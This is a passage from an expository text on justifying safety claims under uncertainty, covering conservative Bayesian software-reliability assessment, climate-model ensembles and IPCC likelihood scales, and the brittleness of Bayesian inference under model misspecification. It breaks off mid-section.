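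Computers have since become much faster, and engineers can use them to simulate a lot of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that this has moved the limits. More of the doubt now concerns the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output was correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, which others often attribute to them. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence.

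### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Some software acts only on demand, such as a program that shuts down a reactor when it overheats. An assessor might be 90% confident, based on the development records, that the program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with this statement.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, keeps all these priors. It updates each one on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, treat this as an optimization over a credal set. Let X be the unknown probability of failure per demand. If the software has handled k demands without failing, the worst-case probability that it will handle the next m is:

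min over priors of E[(1 − X)^(k+m)] / E[(1 − X)^k]

The numerator is the probability of the test record followed by m more successes, and the denominator is the probability of the test record alone. The assessor divides the possible values of X into intervals and states a probability for each. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst prior puts all of each interval's probability on a single point, so finding it requires searching for only a few numbers instead of searching over infinitely many distributions.

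In the example there are two such points. The 90% always goes to the highest failure probability its interval allows, 1 in 10,000. The worst place for the other 10% depends on the tests:

| Failure probability given the other 10% | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Handles the next 1,000 demands, before testing | Same, after 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | 0% | 81.4% | 90.5% |
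| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.7% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 13.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

Before testing, the worst possibility is software that always fails. The probability of completing 1,000 demands without failure is then 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 81.4%. Ten thousand successes rule out software that always fails. The worst-case prior must now include a failure probability low enough for the software to have passed the tests but high enough to make failure in the next 1,000 demands a real risk. The worst such value is about 2 in 10,000.

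More testing would barely help this assessor. The worst case cannot exceed 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, because the assessor's statement does not make a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 any more likely than one of exactly 1 in 10,000. A second statement would help more. If the assessor can also justify 50% confidence that the software fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, the worst case after the same 10,000 successes rises to 96.5%. As the statements become more detailed, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

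An assessor who specifies a prior only partly can need many more failure-free demands to support the same claim. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of failure probability, the number can rise to 46,861.

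If the software in the example had failed once in its 10,000 tests, the worst-case probability would be zero, however many successes followed. The worst prior would put the 90% on software that never fails and the 10% on software that almost always fails. The failure would rule out the first, leaving only the second. Salako and Muhammad defend this answer because the assessor offered no evidence against such a prior. To avoid a result of zero, the assessor has to say how likely the failure probability is to lie between two limits above zero. Their defence is logically sound, but few real assessors would believe that software is either perfect or useless. A result of zero is usually a sign that the assessor has left out something they could have justified.

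### Why each claim needs its own worst case

The prior that is worst for one claim can be fairly harmless for another. Suppose that, after the 10,000 successes, the same assessor wants to claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior for this claim puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 10% just above it. No realistic amount of testing can distinguish these two values, so confidence in the claim stays at 90%. The prior that was worst for the next 1,000 demands, with its 10% at 2 in 10,000, would give 96% confidence in this claim. For the weaker claim that the software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, even the worst prior gives more than 99.99% confidence.

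A safety case that makes several claims therefore needs a separate calculation for each. Combining the results later in the argument may give a figure that is too pessimistic, as it did for the two experts' barriers in a rectangular set.

### When test results are correlated

These calculations assume that test results are independent, but the tests may all be easy in the same way, or a faulty oracle may miss every failure. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for dependence between results in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability of failure on any given demand, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The results are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is greater. If λ is 1, software that passes the first test passes all of them, so a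 million successes provide no more evidence than one.

Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that software fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim a limit of 1 in 10,000. The assessor also gives a 1% probability to positive correlation. The worst prior then contains three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of passing 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1 in 100,000 demands | 75% | 37% |
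| Fails on just over 1 in 10,000, independent tests | 24% | 0.005% |
| Fails on just over 1 in 10,000, perfectly correlated tests | 1% | 99.99% |

Testing soon eliminates the 24%, but it never eliminates the 1%. The worst-case confidence in the claim changes as follows:

| Tests without failure | Independence certain | 1% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
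| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 33.6% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

In the last column, confidence peaks at around 55,000 tests and then collapses. Even software that fails only once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail within a million tests, so a run of a million tests without a failure begins to look like evidence that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for assessors who could state a complete prior for x but gave a 5% probability to positive correlation.

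Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reported bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, if the tests are independent, 100,000 tests without a failure support 99% confidence that the software fails on at most 4.7 in 100,000 demands. Once the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 1 in 10. Belief in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when there are no failures.

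Two things can prevent this collapse in confidence. The first is evidence that the software may have no faults, because fault-free software would produce a perfect record of any length. If the 75% in the example applied to fault-free software, the worst-case confidence would level off at 98.7% instead of falling to zero. The second is a few failures, which show that the tests can detect a failure and rule out perfect correlation. Confidence can then eventually approach 100%, but only after a great many more successes. The best remedy is probably to investigate the correlation itself, for instance by planting known faults to see whether the tests find them.

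### Autonomous vehicles

Salako and Zhao apply the method to autonomous vehicles, counting each mile as one test. The claim is that the vehicles have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers in 2013. The developers' goal is a hundred times stricter, at one per 10 billion miles.

For an assessor who is 90% confident that the developers have met this goal, about 242 million independent miles without a fatal event raise the worst-case confidence in the claim to 99%. But if the assessor assigns a 1% probability to positive correlation between miles, that confidence peaks at 98.8%, after roughly 700 million miles. Correlation is plausible, since a sudden change in road conditions can cause a series of mistakes.

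Salako and Zhao also find that each fatal event greatly increases the number of miles needed. If the events are isolated and the assessor believes in positive correlation at least as strongly as in the developers' goal, the worst-case confidence is zero however far the vehicles drive. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. This rules out the first escape for the driving software, though perhaps not for a simpler program that monitors it.

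### How a proof enters a reliability claim

A belief that software has no faults is worth much more than an equally strong belief that it rarely fails. The following worst cases all assume 10,000 successes and independent tests:

| The assessor's prior belief | Handles the next 1,000 demands | Handles the next million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 90.1% | Practically 0% |
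| 90% confident of no faults | 99.6% | 90.5% |

Software with even a small chance of failing each hour will almost certainly fail over a long enough period, while software without faults never fails. If an assessor is 95% confident that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic faults, the assessor can be at least 95% confident that the fleet will never suffer a catastrophic failure caused by that software. This doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because the software could fail often if it does have faults. But 95% confidence that there are no such faults may be easier to justify than that rate. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that software is free of faults, but not direct evidence of any particular failure rate.

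Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this idea to combine a proof with test results. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

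If both systems were complex programs, an engineer couldn't simply multiply their failure probabilities, any more than for the two sensors in the fog, because a demand that is difficult for one program may well defeat the other too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask a different question about the backup: how likely is it to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail? Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect, so:

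P(both systems fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplication is valid here because imperfection is a property of the backup as a whole. If p_A is known, learning that the backup has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that the main system fails on this demand. The bound is also conservative, since it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the main system fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby put this suspicion into a separate term C, the probability that the two systems share a fault:

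P(both systems fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. Assessors who prefer to state confidence levels can use a rule from later work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same limit for p_B, can be 85% confident that both systems fail together on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

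A proof of correctness reduces p_B but can't make it zero, because the proof may contain an error, the checking software may be faulty, or the specification may leave out something that matters. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software. Better proof checking can lower p_B, but it doesn't reduce C. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, and a C of 1 in 100,000 would account for 99.9% of the sum of the product and C.

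A 2005 incident shows how a shared fault arises. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had judged healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The mistake lay in the requirements for judging a computer's health, so a proof that each component met its own requirements would probably have missed it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend simple, formally verified monitors that check what matters to the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel is in each tank. Such a monitor also adds a risk, because a false alarm can be dangerous if it shuts down something the aircraft needs.

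The value of p_B is the weakest part of the method. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and their figures are judgements. Data could help, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. As AI makes proofs more common, such a record will become easier to collect, at least for software that people go on to use and attack.

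## What do climate scientists conclude from many imperfect models?

Climate scientists cannot run the Earth ahead of time, as engineers can run the software they are assessing, so they depend on dozens of simulations to estimate how much it will warm. These simulations disagree with one another, and all contain known errors. Climate scientists have spent decades working out which conclusions they can support.

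### How the ensemble comes together

Research centres around the world build their own models of the atmosphere, land and oceans. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks them to run the same experiments with the same inputs, so that scientists can see where the models differ. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 centres to contribute to the seventh round.

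Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, separate three sources of uncertainty in climate projections. The first is future emissions, which is the easiest to deal with because each projection assumes a particular emissions scenario, so nobody has to say how likely it is. The second is the chaotic variability of the climate, which modellers address by running the same model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The third is the difference between models.

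Counting models does not turn this difference into a probability. If 6 of 30 models warm by more than 5 °C, it doesn't follow that the chance of such warming is 20%, because the models are not random draws from a population that we know to be centred on the truth. Centres volunteer them, and CMIP accepts as many as it can, which is why climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Centres also borrow ideas, code and whole components from one another. Brunner and colleagues found two versions of the Canadian model CanESM5 practically indistinguishable, although a simple count treats them as independent. And if every centre simplifies clouds in a similar way, all the models may be wrong in the same direction.

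### Three ways to use the models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, used to rely mainly on weighting all models equally, taking their average as the best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. Critics called this "model democracy". According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), the method gave reasonable results largely because the models' spread happened to match what other evidence suggested.

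Brunner and colleagues instead weight each model by its skill and its independence. Let Dᵢ be the distance between model i's simulation of the recent past and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ the distance between models i and j. Before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, the weight of model i is:

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

The sum runs over all the other models j. The numerator shrinks as a model gets further from the observations. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and close to 2 for a model with one near-copy, so two near-copies together get roughly the weight of one model. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the numerator shrinks with distance from the observations, and σ_S sets how similar two models must be to count as near-copies. Brunner and colleagues use σ_D = 0.43 and σ_S = 0.54.

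In an invented example, models A and B are near-copies (S = 0.1) that both project 5 °C of warming. Model C differs from both (S = 1.2) and projects 3 °C.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3 °C |
| All fit the past equally well (D = 0.4) | 25% | 25% | 49% | 4.0 °C |
| C fits the past worse (D = 0.8) | 47% | 47% | 7% | 4.9 °C |

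Brunner and colleagues applied the formula to 33 models from the sixth round, CMIP6. They judged skill by patterns of temperature and air pressure from 1980 to 2014, including the warming trend. The best model received about four times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the three worst each received less than a twentieth of that weight. In a scenario with very high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, relative to 1995–2014, and narrowed the central 66% range by 13%.

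To test the method, they treated a model from the previous round as the real world. They used its simulated past as the observations, weighted the CMIP6 models accordingly, and checked whether the weighted forecast was closer to its simulated future than the unweighted one. They repeated this with 27 models. The median improvement in a standard forecast score was 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but weighting made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases. In the worst case, weighting lowered the forecast, but the model treated as real then warmed more than the unweighted average. The test also can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the stand-in for the real world is itself a model.

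Other weighting schemes can raise the projection instead. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) also weights models by how well they match observations, but its projections are higher than the unweighted ones. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), scientists still do not generally agree on how to use observations of today's climate to narrow climate projections.

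A third method, called an emergent constraint, uses the disagreement between models as data. Suppose that models that show faster warming after 1970 also show more warming in the future. Scientists can fit a line through the models' results and use it to estimate future warming from the observed warming. The estimate depends on which models they use. One such constraint, based on natural temperature swings, gave a best estimate of 2.8 °C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide with the fifth round of models, and 3.7 °C with the sixth. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) therefore widened the range they took from emergent constraints in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. They also declined to combine the individual constraints as independent evidence, because many of them reuse the same models.

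### The hot models

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5–4.5 °C, and the range barely changed for forty years. Then 18% of the CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5 °C. According to Carbon Brief, 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round.

Forster and colleagues trace the higher sensitivity of some of these "hot models" to changes in how simulated clouds outside the tropics respond to warming. These changes came from efforts to make the clouds look more like those in satellite images. Correcting this visible error raised the models' overall sensitivity, and several of the hottest models then matched recent warming and evidence from past climates less well.

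Meanwhile, other scientists were estimating climate sensitivity without taking it from the models' own results. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used three kinds of evidence: how clouds and other processes respond to warming, how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how it behaved in the distant past. They combined them with Bayes' theorem:

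P(S | all evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(processes | S) × P(history | S) × P(distant past | S)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensitivity S of 5 °C instead of 3 °C would make the process evidence 0.5 times as likely, the historical record 0.8 times as likely, and the evidence from the distant past 0.2 times as likely. Multiplying these factors makes 5 °C only 0.08 times as plausible relative to 3 °C as it was before, so several lines of evidence can be strong together even when each is weak.

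The multiplication is valid only if the three lines of evidence are independent once S is fixed, the same condition that applied to experts with private evidence. Sherwood and colleagues judge them largely independent, but warn that scientists use climate models to interpret all three, so an error in the models could affect every factor. They therefore repeated the calculation under other assumptions, and considered what would happen if an entire line of evidence were dismissed. Their main 66% range is 2.6–3.9 °C. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, in *The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections*, compared the CMIP6 models with these results:

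| Range from Sherwood and colleagues | Sensitivity | Models above | Models below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 66% | 2.6–3.9 °C | 17 | 5 |
| Central 90% | 2.3–4.7 °C | 12 | 3 |
| Widest 90% range under other assumptions | 2.0–5.7 °C | 0 | 2 |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about dismissing the hot models, because each is consistent with the evidence under some defensible set of assumptions.

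The Sixth Assessment took a similar approach, adding emergent constraints as a fourth line of evidence. Forster and colleagues settled on a best estimate of 3 °C, a 66% range of 2.5–4 °C and a 90% range of 2–5 °C. They used judgement rather than a single formula. For instance, they placed each end of the 66% range about halfway between the best estimate and the end of the 90% range. For the first time, the models' own sensitivities did not directly inform the result.

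To project global temperature, the IPCC averaged three studies that had adjusted the models to fit past warming, then combined the average with a simple model tuned to the new sensitivity range. Depending on the scenario, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2–0.7 °C compared with the raw CMIP6 average. But the adjusted projections covered only a few global quantities, so a scientist studying rainfall in one region still had to use the raw ensemble. Carbon Brief's article suggests two solutions. One is to keep only models whose warming in a standard experiment, with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, falls in the IPCC's 66% range, which discards 40% of the ensemble. The other is to compare all the models at the same level of warming, say 2 °C, whenever each one reaches it. This separates the effects of 2 °C of warming from the question of when the world reaches it.

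Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the first solution in a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that simulations from these models still show what would happen if sensitivity were very high. Carbon Brief agrees that researchers should use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, but objects to letting them raise the average. Evidence against a model can justify removing it from a best estimate, but leaving it out of a worst case requires much stronger evidence.

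### Confidence and likelihood

When the IPCC reports a range, it uses two scales that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. It is not a probability. Likelihood is a probability in words:

| Term | Probability |
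|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A single finding can be rated on both scales. The Sixth Assessment gives a 90% range for sensitivity of 2 °C to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end, because no line of evidence rules out higher values.

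The guidance note tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because knowing that a coin is fair is different from knowing nothing about the coin. Where knowledge is very poor, authors should describe the evidence without giving a number. With somewhat better knowledge, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a full distribution or a set of distributions. When a conclusion depends on another finding, the note also asks authors to report their certainty in each separately. A conditional guarantee likewise needs one statement of certainty for the guarantee and another for the assumption it depends on.

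In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so authors can use the word to allow for errors that the models do not show. In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC took the range that covered 90% of the models' warming projections and called it only "likely". Only 10% of the projections fell outside that range, but the label allowed for a chance of up to 34% that the real result would. A "likely" range can therefore be wider than the range that covers 66% of the models' projections. The extra allowance came from expert judgement, and no calculation shows that it was large enough. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty about a model's structure.

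Readers often miss these distinctions. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. David Budescu and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) and found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, so "very likely" sounded less likely and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. Report writers have trouble with the scales too. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that they applied the scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the difference between the scales remains unclear.

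### When the models leave out the danger: ice sheets

The IPCC decided that one range of projections was not enough for sea-level rise. The largest unknown is how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will shrink. Ice can collapse through processes that glaciologists have hardly observed and that many models omit, so agreement between those models is weak evidence about the risk of collapse.

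For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts how much snowfall, melting and ice flow would change each ice sheet in two scenarios, one with 2 °C of warming and one with 5 °C. The experts gave ranges at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, and the researchers weighted their answers with Cooke's classical model. The experts also judged how these processes depend on one another, because bad outcomes are more likely to coincide if they share a cause.

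| Warming | Median contribution of the ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers, Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile of total sea-level rise in the hotter scenario at more than 2 metres. That estimate was more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment. The 95th percentile is also much further from the median than it would be in a symmetric distribution, so a planner who looked only at the median would miss most of the danger. These figures are still judgements about events without precedent, and a test on an ice-sheet panel showed that Cooke's weights can change substantially with the choice of seed questions.

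The Sixth Assessment kept such estimates apart from its main projection. For very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes rated at least medium confidence. This range spans the outer edges of a probability box containing several rival projections. The report separately warns, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. The higher figure draws on Bamber's panel and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The headline statements in the IPCC's *Climate Change* also list ice-sheet collapse among the unlikely outcomes that belong in any risk assessment.

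Forster and colleagues considered whether to frame their combined estimate of climate sensitivity in terms of deep uncertainty, and decided that this was unnecessary. They thought it improbable that all the lines of evidence were biased together, and found that no single line determined the result. The lines of evidence on ice sheets did not agree in this way. Examining the lines of evidence in each case seems the right way to decide whether a probability distribution is justified.

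### Can a small structural error defeat a probability forecast?

Some critics think that climate scientists still trust their probabilities too much. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a model with slightly wrong equations can give badly wrong probabilities, even if the forecaster knows the starting conditions almost perfectly. Their example is a simple model of a population that changes from one step to the next, where x is the population as a share of its maximum:

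- Model: next x = 4y, where y = x(1 − x)
- True system: next x = 4y − 0.08y + 0.32y²

Starting from the same x, the model and the true system differ by at most 0.005 after one step. Suppose a forecaster knows that x starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and runs the model from many points in that interval. After eight steps, the results all lie between 0.42 and 0.48, but the true x is between 0.32 and 0.37. The forecaster would give the true value zero probability, and running the model from more starting points would not help.

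*Escape from Model-land* (Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, 2019) argues that a probability calculated from climate models describes "model-land", the world inside the models, until experts judge how far it applies to the real world. Experts have to make this judgment because nobody can correct probabilities for the climate of 2100 the way weather forecasters correct theirs, by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened.

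Frigg and other critics made this argument against the British government's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for local changes in squares 25 km wide as late as the 2080s. The scientists who made the projections had added a term for structural error, which they estimated from the differences between their own model and other centres' models. The critics objected that such a term can't include errors that all the models share.

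Defenders of the models reply that climate projections concern long-run averages, not the exact state of the system at one moment. Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin (2016) argue along these lines in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*. The population example partly supports them, because the long-run average of x is 0.5 in the model and differs by less than 1% in the true system. Global temperature must also obey conservation of energy, which limits how far off a model can be. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Fourteen matched after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences.

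The defenders have the better case for global temperature, where several kinds of evidence agree and past forecasts have done well, but the critics are more convincing on local extremes and ice sheets, where a missing process can change the average itself. Safety proofs are usually more like local extremes and ice sheets, since they concern a particular rare event and seldom have decades of forecasts to check.

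### The next round

CMIP7 is now producing results. Dingley and colleagues expected the first data by the summer of 2026 and most of the rest by the end of the year. In November, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar by a European ocean-modelling project, presented findings from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. CMIP now requires standard documentation for every model, which should make shared components easier to trace. The designers of its scenarios have dropped the very high emissions behind the 3.7 °C projection. They consider those emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper and climate policies have taken effect.

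The IPCC is drafting its Seventh Assessment, but as of May 2026 governments had not agreed when to publish it. The likelihood scale has changed little since 2010, and the Sixth Assessment's *Summary for Policymakers* uses the same scale as the Fifth Assessment. Background material for the IPCC's methods workshops (IPCC, 2026) covers artificial intelligence and systematic reviews of evidence.

AI also makes larger ensembles easier to produce, because machine-learned emulators run much faster than the climate models they imitate. But Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, reports that atmospheric emulators that do well at short-term forecasts gave very diverse and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raised ocean temperatures everywhere at once. The emulators had learned correlations from past weather, such as the tendency of one day to resemble the next, rather than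 the physics that would apply in a warmer world. Running such an emulator a thousand times would sample familiar conditions more fully without adding evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### What an ensemble can add to a safety proof

If a verifier finds a controller safe in all 33 models it checks, the highest risk among them is an upper bound for the ensemble but not for the real world. Even under the generous assumption that the real world is a random draw from the same source as the models, the real risk would be higher than in all 33 with a probability of 1 in 34, or about 3%. Getting this probability below 0.5% would take at least 200 independently developed models, and no number of models is enough if they all omit the same process.

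Two of the climate scientists' practices would still be useful to verifiers. The first is the pretend-world test, in which an engineer could leave out one team's model, derive a safety bound from the others, and check whether the bound holds in the omitted model. A failure would show that the set of models is too small, but a pass would not show that it is large enough. The second is the IPCC's practice of giving a separate warning about sea level. A safety case could similarly state the bound that holds for every model in the set, then list the dangers that none of the models includes, with the experts' reasons for taking them seriously.

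## What if the truth lies outside every model considered?

A safety case can list dangers that its models omit, but only those that somebody has thought of. Updating on test data with Bayes' theorem may not expose the rest, because the theorem only compares the models with one another. If all the models are wrong, belief still moves to whichever fits the data best.

### Becoming certain of a wrong model

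Suppose an analyst considers two models, one with a 0.1% probability of harm per trial and the other with 0.2%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The true probability is 1%, so 1,000 trials produce about ten accidents. The odds in favour of the 0.2% model are then:

(0.002/0.001)¹⁰ × (0.998/0.999)⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 380

The analyst is now 99.7% sure that the probability of harm is 0.2%, and further trials will only increase this confidence. The system passes a 0.5% limit although its true risk is twice the limit.

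*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) explains that, under certain regularity conditions, belief settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In the example, the 0.2% model is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.0081 nats compared with 0.0141 nats for the 0.1% model.

The analyst could catch this mistake by checking how well the winning model predicts the data. If the rate were 0.2%, the chance of ten or more accidents in 1,000 trials would be less than 1 in 20,000.

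Mistakes about events that seldom appear in the data are harder to catch. Owhadi and colleagues consider an analyst who assumes that measurements follow a bell curve. Even if they don't, the analyst's beliefs settle on the bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. That curve puts the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean at about 2 in a billion. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can put it as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. A moderate amount of data would expose a distribution that extreme, but not necessarily one with a bell-shaped middle and heavier tails.

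Suppose that 999 readings in 1,000 come from one bell curve and the remaining one comes from a curve ten times as wide. About 1 reading in 1,900 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Yet more than a third of samples of 1,000 readings would contain none from the wide curve.

### Can a tiny error in the model reverse the conclusion?

Owhadi and colleagues proved that Bayesian inference can give a completely wrong answer even when the model is nearly correct, a property they call brittleness. Engineers accept that their models are slightly wrong, but they expect such models to give nearly correct answers.

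Suppose an analyst is 99% confident in a theory that puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, and gives 1% to a theory that puts it at 5%. A thermometer then reads 71.3824 °C. This exact reading had a probability of 1 in 100,000 under both theories, so the analyst's confidence in each stays the same, and the overall risk is about 0.15%. Suppose instead that the first theory had made this one reading a million times less likely, with the removed probability spread over the other readings. No event's probability under that theory would change by more than 1 in 100,000. But after seeing the reading, the analyst would be more than 99.9% sure of the second theory and would put the risk at 5%.

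The first brittleness theorem generalizes this trick. The distance between two distributions is defined as the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. For any distance, however small, there is a level of measurement precision beyond which the answers from models within that distance of the original can, after the data arrive, cover at least the whole range of values the analyst originally thought possible. This holds for any number of data points. The main condition is that the probability of any single reading shrinks towards zero as measurements become more precise, which is true of most models of continuous quantities. A second theorem gives a similar result when the analyst specifies only a finite number of features, such as the average and the spread.

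Bayesian inference is robust to small errors when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Recording data coarsely therefore helps, and counts of accidents avoid the problem of brittleness. Misspecification can still affect inferences from these counts, as it did for the analyst who became certain of 0.2%.

An obvious objection is that nobody would build a model with a hole exactly where the data later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out such analyses altogether. Another objection is that models with a hole make the observed data very improbable, so analysts could exclude them. Owhadi and colleagues tried this by requiring every model to agree with a reference, to within a factor γ, on the probability of each data point. In one of their examples, the highest estimate of the probability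 that a quantity exceeds a threshold is 50% before any data. After n precise data points it is:

1 / (1 + γ⁻²ⁿ)

With γ = 1.01, which allows a difference of about 1%, the highest estimate is 88% after 100 data points and almost 100% after 1,000. With γ = 1, it stays at 50%, but the data are then equally probable under every model, so nobody can learn from them. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

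They also acknowledge that the worst case for one set of data isn't the only measure of robustness. Analysts could instead ask how much the answers would vary over the data sets they might plausibly see. This seems the fairer test of ordinary modelling, because an honest mistake is unlikely to be tailored to the data. The theorems therefore don't show that most Bayesian analyses are badly wrong, only that a model's being close to the truth isn't enough to guarantee that a safety case's conclusion is nearly right.

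### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Instead of asking how wrong the model is, we can ask how likely it is to be unsound and add that possibility to the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this for catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound:

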